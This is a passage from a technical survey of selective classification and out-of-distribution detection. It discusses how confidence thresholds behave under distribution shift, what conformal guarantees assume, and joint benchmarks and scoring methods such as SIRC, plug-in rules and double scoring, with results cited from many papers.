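In rain, the ranking did not get worse. But a threshold chosen to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted, averaged over scans, let the share rise from 9% to 17%. The threshold still rejected nearly the same proportions of right and wrong detections, so the increase came from having more wrong detections and from how they were spread over the scans. (The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so the rain may not be the cause.)

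From nuScenes to KITTI, the ranking improved a lot, but the share of wrong detections that the old threshold accepted rose from 8% to about 25%. The scores had shifted, as in the last row of the blurred-photograph example. Each dataset had its own trained detector, so this tests moving a threshold between systems as well as between places. With distant cars, the ranking got worse and mistakes became more common.

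A stricter threshold also rejects correct detections. With a limit of 1% wrong detections, the thresholds that still met the limit after the data changed accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the driving system would get no information about the other cars.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive together

A ranking can work well on each of two sources but less well when they are mixed. For example, the AUROC-f is 0.89 for sharp photographs alone and for blurred ones with raised scores alone, but 0.80 for an equal mix of the two. It is lower for the mix because many wrong predictions about blurred photographs score as high as right predictions about sharp ones.

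In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. The training data came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested the model on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, and between 18% and 48% on the other datasets. When its top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the others, so a single threshold accepted too many of the unfamiliar questions.

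Their remedy was a second classifier that predicted whether an answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, always a different one from the dataset in the test. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer with 80% accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets:

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
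|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect order | 74.9% |

Training the second classifier on examples from one unfamiliar source helped it with another, though training it on SQuAD alone gave most of the gain. When all the questions came from a single source, MSP did about as well as the second classifier. Kamath and colleagues used the answers to the test questions to find the coverage at 80% accuracy, so these figures compare rankings and don't show what error rate a threshold chosen in advance would have given.

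### Do the best scores stay the best?

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) recommend the margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, for ranking predictions when the data include shifted inputs. Unlike MSP, the margin ranks predictions in the same order after temperature scaling. On ImageNet, with a large network called EVA, the margin had an AURC (times 1,000) of 23.9, compared with 33.8 for MSP and 69.0 for energy. Adding corrupted copies of the images raised these figures to 47.7, 59.3 and 111, respectively.

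The margin's lead did not extend to the wildlife photographs of iWildCam or to Amazon product reviews, where it was about level with MSP, with or without shifted data. On iWildCam, the distance-based KNN score had an AURC of 153 on ID images, against 100 for MSP, but when images from new locations were added, KNN had 107 and MSP 101. A test on ID images alone would have made KNN look like a much poorer choice than it did on the combined data.

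Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible score for separating right predictions from wrong ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is

p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)

where p_right is the density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_wrong the density of those it gets wrong. How common x is cancels out of the ratio, so this score ranks inputs in the same order as the exact probability of being right. A pure covariate shift would leave that order alone. To estimate the ratio, they compare an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. They then add the margin.

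They also report a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one, so it partly removes the effect of a lower accuracy. The results for EVA, with ordinary AURC multiplied by 1,000 and the normalised figure in brackets:

| Score | ImageNet | With sketches added | With corrupted images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.2 (0.256) | 81.5 (0.319) | 64.1 (0.215) |
| Energy | 68.2 (0.590) | 140 (0.641) | 111 (0.474) |
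| Margin | 23.3 (0.161) | 59.0 (0.197) | 55.0 (0.163) |
| Mahalanobis ratio plus margin | 22.6 (0.155) | 54.5 (0.172) | 51.2 (0.143) |

With corrupted images, MSP's AURC nearly doubles while its normalised AURC improves, so the increase comes from the extra mistakes, not a worse ranking. With sketches, the ranking also gets somewhat worse. But every shifted test also includes the ordinary ImageNet images, which can make the ranking look better than it is on the shifted images alone. If confidence drops on corrupted images and most of the mistakes are there, a score's measured ranking improves just because it separates the two groups.

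The same paper tested CLIP, a vision-language model. With corrupted images added, MSP had a normalised AURC of 0.328, while energy had 1.59, worse than a random order. Energy was already poor on ordinary ImageNet, at 0.901, so its weakness was visible in the ID result.

Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classifiers fell further short of a perfect ordering of inputs as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more strongly, and also fell short on tissue images from a new hospital. The two authors take this as a sign that the inputs left after abstaining are no longer the easy ones. But their measure is not normalised, so it can grow just because the classifier makes more mistakes. The higher AURCs that Jaeger and colleagues found on corrupted images could have the same cause. With TRUST, accuracy at a new hospital still rose at every step as coverage fell.

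None of these comparisons tests a threshold carried over from ID data. Liang and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of threshold to future work.

### Language models and harder questions

For language models, a shift in the data may mean harder questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) chose thresholds for an error rate of at most 10%. With a threshold chosen on easy questions, the language model Qwen was wrong on 23.3% of the hard questions it answered. A threshold chosen on hard questions was so strict that models answered almost none of the easy ones.

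The result depends heavily on how "hard" is defined. The 23.3% comes from a test that used another model's score to identify the hard questions. When the test used the tested model's own score, the hard questions were by definition the ones on which it had low confidence. The error rate was then zero almost automatically, because the threshold rejected all of them.

Thresholds don't always fail this badly. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds for long factual answers on the LongFact benchmark and applied them to another benchmark, FactScore. The error rates were higher than on LongFact but still roughly matched the targets, especially the strict ones.

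Missing evidence can be harder to detect than a new topic. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) studied a vision-language model that answers questions about videos. Raising the confidence threshold seemed to work on ordinary videos, but the model's confidence fell too little when the visual evidence got worse.

### What a guarantee assumes

Some methods come with a guarantee, for instance that with 95% confidence, at most 2.5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The sharp photographs from the first example would support this claim, because 10 of the 730 accepted predictions were wrong. If the true rate were 2.5% or more, a sample of 730 would contain so few errors less than 5% of the time. (The user must fix the threshold before looking at this sample, or correct for having tried several.)

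The calculation assumes that the calibration examples are a random sample of the predictions to come. Many guarantees state this as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the future ones would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but sharp photographs followed by blurred ones don't, because the blurred ones always come last. The 2.5% limit still holds for sharp photographs, but the error rate on the blurred ones is 7.7% or 21.9%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which applies such guarantees to how long language models reason, notes that "distribution shift tends to break all guarantees". *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no protection against shift and uses a newer version of the ImageNet test set only as a stress test.

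Weighting the calibration examples can restore a guarantee under covariate shift. Suppose 10% of the calibration photographs show night scenes, but half of the new ones will. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 5 and each daytime one a weight of 0.56, so the weighted sample has the new mix. In general, the weight of an input x is its density among the new inputs divided by its density among the calibration inputs. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses these weights in a guarantee on selective risk.

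Weighting can't help if the calibration data contain no night scenes. If they contain only a few, those few count for half of the result, so the estimate is less certain. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that large weights may require a larger calibration sample, while capping them generally biases the estimate. If the user has to estimate the weights, the guarantee must also allow for errors in them.

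Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, show how costly that can be. They want to certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage on shifted data. If the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, they prove that no method can do this reliably for every such shift, however many examples it has. They also ran simulations in 1,024 settings:

| Method | Settings with a certificate | Settings with a significant violation |
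|---|---|---|
| Their method, exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Their method, estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Simple plug-in threshold, no guarantee | – | 662 |

When the weights are estimated, the method avoids issuing false certificates mainly by withholding certificates. It also issued no certificate for the move from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, which Kamath and colleagues' model had answered correctly only 40% of the time.

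### What to measure again

Sometimes an ID test and the new accuracy are enough to forecast the new error rate. If the threshold still accepts the same proportions of right and wrong predictions, the ratio of wrong to right among the accepted predictions grows in step with the ratio among all predictions. In clear weather, 33% of Patel and Jung's detections were wrong, and 12% of the accepted ones when all scans are pooled. With 42% wrong in rain, this rule gives

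(42/58) × (12/88) / (33/67) = 0.20

or 0.20 wrong detections for each right one, which is a selective risk of 17%. Patel and Jung measured 17%. The same rule would fail for the move from nuScenes to KITTI, where the threshold accepted three times the share of wrong detections.

The user can't tell from the ID test which case applies. The user can check coverage and the distribution of the scores without labels, and a sudden change in either is a good reason to stop relying on the old threshold. But coverage can stay the same while errors multiply, as happened with the blurred photographs. Measuring the new error rate requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

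The number of accepted examples needed to confirm that a classifier meets an error limit depends on how close its true error rate is to that limit. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate this number for a system that must certify that at least 90% of accepted predictions are right in each of 50 groups. For an 80% chance of certification, each group needs 450 accepted examples if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. If a change in the data raised the error rate from 5% to 9%, the system would still meet the 90% requirement, but confirming this would take about 30 times as many examples.

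Examples from the same recording provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples. Patel and Jung had around 400 rainy test scans, but these came from only 9 to 12 continuous recordings, in which neighbouring scans show nearly the same cars. Even if no accepted detection were wrong, their test would need at least 36 independent recordings to confirm a 10% error limit, and 368 to confirm a 1% limit. When they counted recordings instead of scans, they could no longer tell whether the clear-weather threshold met its limit in rain.

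## Can one test measure both kinds of failure?

Misprediction detection leaves out inputs from new classes, and OOD detection rewards accepting in-distribution (ID) inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A joint test avoids both problems by grouping ID mistakes with inputs from new classes, separate from correct ID predictions.

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier for lions and tigers. It should accept a lion that it recognises, but reject a leopard, a car, or a tiger that it mistakes for a lion. They compared existing methods on this task. A deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, did best overall, but each method worked only on some kinds of unknown. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution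 Data*, named the task selective classification with OOD data, the term most later work uses.

In the ten-image example, the four correct predictions now form pairs with the two ID mistakes and with the four OOD images:

| Score | Correct vs ID mistakes | Correct vs OOD | Joint AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 14/16 | 21/24 = 0.875 |
| B | 1/8 | 16/16 | 17/24 = 0.708 |

Score A wins, although score B was perfect at OOD detection. Pairs of an ID mistake and an OOD image don't count, because the system should reject both. (FD-Shifts removes ID mistakes from its new-class tests for a similar reason.)

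The result depends on how many ID mistakes and OOD images the test contains. Xia and Bouganis point out that the joint AUROC is an average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by these numbers. If the test had more than 12 OOD images instead of four, and the success rates stayed the same, score B would have the higher joint AUROC.

### The probability that an answer is right

An answer is right only if the input is ID and the classifier is right about it. The ideal score is therefore a product:

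q(x) = P(ID | x) × m(x)

Here m(x) is the largest class probability from Chow's rule, and

P(ID | x) = π p_in(x) / (π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x))

where π is the share of inputs that are ID. If all accepted errors cost the same, no score separates right answers from the rest better than q(x).

The earlier example had two familiar classes centred at −1 and +1 and a new class at 6. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the joint AUROCs are:

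| Score | Joint AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.11 |
| ID density / OOD density | 0.93 |
| Product, q(x) | 0.97 |

Changing π can change the best order in the joint task, whereas in each separate test it only moved the best threshold. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, an answer at x = 1 is right 88% of the time and an answer at x = 3 is right 86%. If only 1% of the inputs come from the new class, an answer at x = 1 is still right 88% of the time, but an answer at x = 3 is right 99.6% of the time. So no single order is best for every mix, even when all the densities are known. Moving the new class would also change the order.

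Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, state the task in a way that avoids π. The user chooses a minimum share of ID inputs to accept, and how heavily accepted OOD inputs count against ID errors. The best rule then rejects x when

r(x) + k × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > threshold

where r(x) is the chance that the prediction is wrong if the input is ID, and k follows from the user's choices. On a graph of r(x) against the density ratio, the boundary between accepting and rejecting is a straight line. A cut-off on q(x) also gives a straight line, with a slope that depends on π and on the cut-off.

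Their version still needs p_out. They prove that no method trained only on ID data can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis propose a combination that keeps MSP in charge unless the network's features look unusual. They call it SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(S − a) / s))

S is a score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs. One choice of S is based on the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the ID data. The constant s is the standard deviation of S on ID data, and a is the mean of S on the same data minus 3s, so setting up the method requires no OOD data.

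For an input with an average S, the second factor is 1.05, and the ranking is almost the same as MSP's. When S is five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. A prediction with an MSP of 0.99 then gets −0.084 and ranks below an ordinary prediction with an MSP of 0.95, which gets about −0.053. But SIRC can't detect unfamiliar inputs that the network labels with full confidence, because an input with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the highest possible score, zero, whatever its features are.

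They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nine OOD datasets. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correct ID predictions. The table gives the percentage of each unwanted group that the system also accepted:

| Score | ID mistakes | OOD, average | Similar ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 29.1 |
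| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 11.0 |

SIRC catches as many ID mistakes as MSP and accepts fewer OOD images on average, while energy and ViM accept far more mistakes. SIRC's advantage over MSP comes from inputs such as noise, and it does no better than MSP on new classes that resemble the old ones. When the residual is misleading, SIRC does only slightly worse than MSP. On frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual alone was worse than guessing, SIRC accepted 27.3% of the frames, compared with 26.5% for MSP and 44.6% for ViM.

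### The plug-in rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, start from the best rule instead. In their version the user limits the total share of rejections. The solution is again a straight line, which SIRC's formula doesn't match. They put existing scores into the best rule and reject an input when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − MSP) + c_out / S > c_in

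where c_in is the cost of rejecting an ID input, c_out is the cost of accepting an OOD one, and S stands in for p_in(x)/p_out(x). If the estimates of the class probabilities and the density ratio are accurate, the rule is close to the best possible.

The weak point is S. An OOD score computed from features isn't a density ratio, and a value of 20 doesn't mean that the input is 20 times as likely to be ID. In their ImageNet tests with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the plug-in rule gained more than SIRC on some datasets and lost more on others. The figures are areas under a risk curve in which an accepted OOD image counts three times as much as an accepted ID mistake, so lower is better:

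| OOD dataset | MSP | SIRC (residual) | Plug-in (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in rule did worse than plain MSP on all eight OOD datasets when the total size of the features replaced the residual.

An experiment by Franc and colleagues suggests that a good estimate of the density ratio matters more than the exact formula. To estimate the ratio, they trained a simple classifier to tell ImageNet features from those of each OOD dataset. On SSB-hard, their measure of joint risk was 17.5 with MSP and 6.1 with the straight-line rule. SIRC with the same ratio had 13.2 with its standard settings and 6.6 with settings tuned on the test data, so most of its deficit came from the settings. The straight-line rule had no consistent advantage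 over SIRC when ordinary OOD scores replaced the learned ratio.

The classifier had trained on up to half the images in each OOD dataset, so it may partly have recognised the dataset's source, as the earlier oracle may have. A more practical version reached 6.4 using an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, such as a deployed system might record. This version would still need the recorded inputs to resemble later ones.

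### Counting covariate shift as well

The joint task described so far leaves out covariate shift. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) includes it by making failure detection the goal, as Guérin and colleagues had recommended. The system should then reject every input that the classifier in use gets wrong.

Their results show the problem with a fixed OOD label. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 was 36.2% accurate, and a ResNet-50 from the vision-language model CLIP was 60.6% accurate. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 71.6% of the artistic images for the standard network and 92.3% for CLIP. A test that counted every artistic image as OOD would rate CLIP much worse than the standard network, mostly because CLIP accepts more images that it can classify. Even so, the system accepted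 and misclassified at least 32% of the images with CLIP and at least 35% with the standard network.

Averly and Chao report results separately for ID mistakes, covariate shift and new classes. MSP was the best of five scores at catching ID mistakes with every network, and generally the best under covariate shift. No score was best overall for new classes.

They also change how to set the threshold. The usual rule accepts 95% of all ID inputs, including many that the classifier gets wrong. Accepting 95% of the correct ID predictions instead allows a higher threshold, since mistakes tend to have lower scores. All five scores then accepted fewer new-class images. MSP improved the most and matched more elaborate scores, so part of its apparent weakness at OOD detection came from setting the threshold low enough to accept misclassified ID inputs.

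### Two scores and two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues argue that joint tests shouldn't force a system to rely on one score. Their system accepts a prediction only if

S_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and S_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

S_OOD is an OOD score and S_ID is a confidence score, usually MSP. Each has its own threshold τ. The two-stage filter for medical images had the same form. They propose two double-scoring (DS) measures for such systems.

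DS-F1 describes the best single setting. For each pair of thresholds,

precision = correct predictions accepted / all predictions accepted

recall = correct predictions accepted / all ID inputs

DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs

The recall formula counts in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so even a perfect detector can't reach 100%. For a classifier with accuracy a, the maximum is 2a/(1 + a), or 87% at an accuracy of 77%.

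DS-AURC covers all levels of caution. Coverage is now the share of ID inputs accepted, and the risk counts both ID mistakes and OOD inputs as errors:

risk = (ID mistakes accepted + OOD inputs accepted) / all predictions accepted

Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages over all levels.

For example, with the ten images, using score B for S_OOD with a threshold of 0.5 removes all four OOD images. Using score A for S_ID with a threshold of 0.80 then keeps all four correct predictions and one mistake.

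| Scores used | Best F1 | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.67 | 0.256 |
| B alone | 0.67 | 0.567 |
| B for OOD, A for mistakes | 0.73 | 0.131 |

Li and colleagues applied the measures to CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and to ImageNet with a vision transformer, using OpenOOD's near and far groups. The table gives AURC, or DS-AURC for the pair of scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Scores used | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
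|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| ViM alone | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |
| MSP and ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |

Adding ViM to MSP on CIFAR-100 lowers the figure by 13% for far OOD but by only 2% for near OOD. F1 improves less, from 57.0% to 58.9% for far OOD and from 67.42% to 67.46% for near OOD. In the same experiments, the older combinations, SIRC and the plug-in rule with the residual, were slightly better than MSP by AURC on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet.

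### Gains that the definitions guarantee

Double scoring with the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the better single score, because if one threshold is low enough to accept everything, acceptance depends only on the other score. Li and colleagues prove this, but they still present the consistent improvement over single scores as evidence for double scoring, when the only open question is how large the gain is.

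Small gains in DS-AURC are weak evidence of real improvement. Pairing MSP with itself can't change any decision, yet it lowers the far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 from 368.1 to 367.6, because DS-AURC uses the lowest risk within each narrow range of coverage.

Some of the supplementary results also seem to be wrong. The acceptance rule treats the two scores alike, so swapping their roles shouldn't change the result. But the near-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 is 198.4 with MSP as the ID score and ViM as the OOD score, and 673.0 with the roles swapped. The higher figure is far worse than MSP alone, which the proof rules out. The most likely cause seems to be a problem in the search for thresholds. The main results, which use MSP as the ID score, are consistent with the guarantee.

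A more serious limitation is that both measures choose the thresholds using the labels of the test data, including which inputs are OOD. A user has to choose them beforehand. One experiment imitates this. It chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The OOD score was ReAct. F1, in percent:

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Thresholds chosen on the test data |
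|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still beats using ReAct alone by 1.1 points, which was not guaranteed here, but this is only one combination of datasets and scores. The pair loses 5.9 points when thresholds have to be chosen in advance, several times the gain from adding a second score. The best MSP threshold in the pair was 0.927 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and 0.371 with MNIST, so thresholds that suit one kind of unfamiliar input can be far from right for another.

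In theory, a single score is enough, because q(x) already combines both kinds of doubt. Two fixed thresholds can be worse. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if the input has at least a 90% chance of being ID and the answer has at least a 90% chance of being right when the input is ID. The system accepts an answer that just meets both thresholds, which is right 81% of the time, but rejects one that is right 89% of the time on an input that is certainly ID. Two thresholds are still useful because nobody knows q(x), and they avoid putting two unrelated scores on a common scale.

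Shin and Kim combine MSP and a feature-based distance into a single score by converting both to percentiles and adding the logarithms, with a weight chosen on ID data. Their feature score uses the residual to measure how typical the input is of its predicted class, since they found that most other feature information duplicated MSP. The combination matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 tests by excess AURC. All of those tests involved mistakes on familiar classes, so they don't measure how well the score would reject inputs from new classes.

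### Choosing between training methods

Joint measures are meant to settle cases in which the separate tests disagree. Li and colleagues give the example of CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image onto another and mixes the labels. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved detection of MNIST digits with KLM, a score that compares the softmax output with typical outputs for each class. But it was worse at ranking ID mistakes. Ordinary training did better on both joint measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

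That verdict changes with the OOD score. Over the whole far-OOD group, with MSP as the ID score, DS-AURC was:

| OOD score | Ordinary training | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 367.6 | 427.0 |
| KLM | 351.1 | 390.8 |
| OpenMax | 365.9 | 350.2 |
| KNN | 334.7 | 312.5 |

CutMix performs best with KNN and with OpenMax, which adjusts the class scores to allow for an unknown class. On near OOD, ordinary training performs best with each of the four scores. A joint measure therefore compares combinations of training method and score, and can't rank the training methods by themselves.

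Their own training method, SURE+, gives a clearer result. It builds on SURE, an earlier method for predicting failures, and trains on blended images and on images mixed with textures. It also looks for flat minima, as FMFP does, and keeps a running average of the weights. With MSP as the only score on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AURC, ID only | AUROC-OOD, near (%) | AUROC-OOD, far (%) |
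|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| SURE+ | 81.7 | 39.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

SURE improves misprediction detection but makes OOD detection worse, while SURE+ improves both. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in AURC, because the excess AURC also falls, from 33.7 with ordinary training to 21.5. On the joint test with KNN as the OOD score, SURE+ lowers DS-AURC from 197.3 to 173.5 for near OOD and from 334.7 to 252.9 for far OOD.

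SURE+ doesn't get the best result in every setting. With a large vision transformer on ImageNet and the Mahalanobis score, AugMix, a simpler method that trains on randomly altered copies of images, had a better near-OOD DS-AURC than SURE+ (140.5 compared with 154.6).

### How many unfamiliar inputs should the test contain?

If a joint benchmark uses every test image, the dataset sizes determine the mix of ID and OOD inputs. With OpenOOD's ImageNet data, 52% of the inputs are OOD when the OOD set is SSB-hard, and 12% when it is NINCO. A classifier with 82% accuracy that accepts every input would be wrong 61% of the time with SSB-hard and 28% with NINCO.

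This may explain an odd result for CIFAR-100. MSP separates ID images from near and far OOD almost equally well, with AUROCs of 80.8% and 79.3%, yet its joint AURC is 202.6 for near OOD and 368.1 for far OOD. A larger number of far-OOD images would have this effect. Li and colleagues don't state the proportions, but we can work out a minimum for the MNIST experiment. Accepting every image yields an F1 of 2a/(2 + k), where a is the accuracy on ID images and k is the number of OOD images per ID image. The best threshold for MSP must do at least as well, and it reached only 27.2%. With an accuracy of about 77%, there must therefore have been at least 3.7 MNIST images for every CIFAR-100 image, a proportion that few image classifiers will encounter in use.

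Xia and Bouganis varied the mix of ID and OOD inputs. MSP was best when ID mistakes made up most of the risk, but other methods matched or beat it as the share of OOD inputs grew. Energy and ViM beat it only on the far-OOD datasets.

Separate results let readers work out the joint error rate for their own mix. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the classifier was wrong on 19% of ID images, and each threshold accepted 95% of the correct predictions. Combining these figures with the shares of ID mistakes and OOD images accepted gives the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong:

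| Share of inputs that are OOD | MSP | Energy | SIRC (MSP and residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.9 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 16.1 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 40.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 |

Energy is clearly worse than MSP in the top two rows and better in the last. A joint test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images would give only the last row, and no one could work out the other rows from it.

A single joint number also doesn't show which failures remain. In the ten-image example, Score B gets 17/24 by ordering all 16 OOD pairs correctly but only one of the eight mistake pairs. A score that ordered all eight mistake pairs correctly but only nine of the OOD pairs would get the same total. Score B would suit a sorting system that receives many unfamiliar objects and rarely confuses familiar ones. The other score would suit a clinic where nearly all scans show conditions the classifier was trained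 to recognize.
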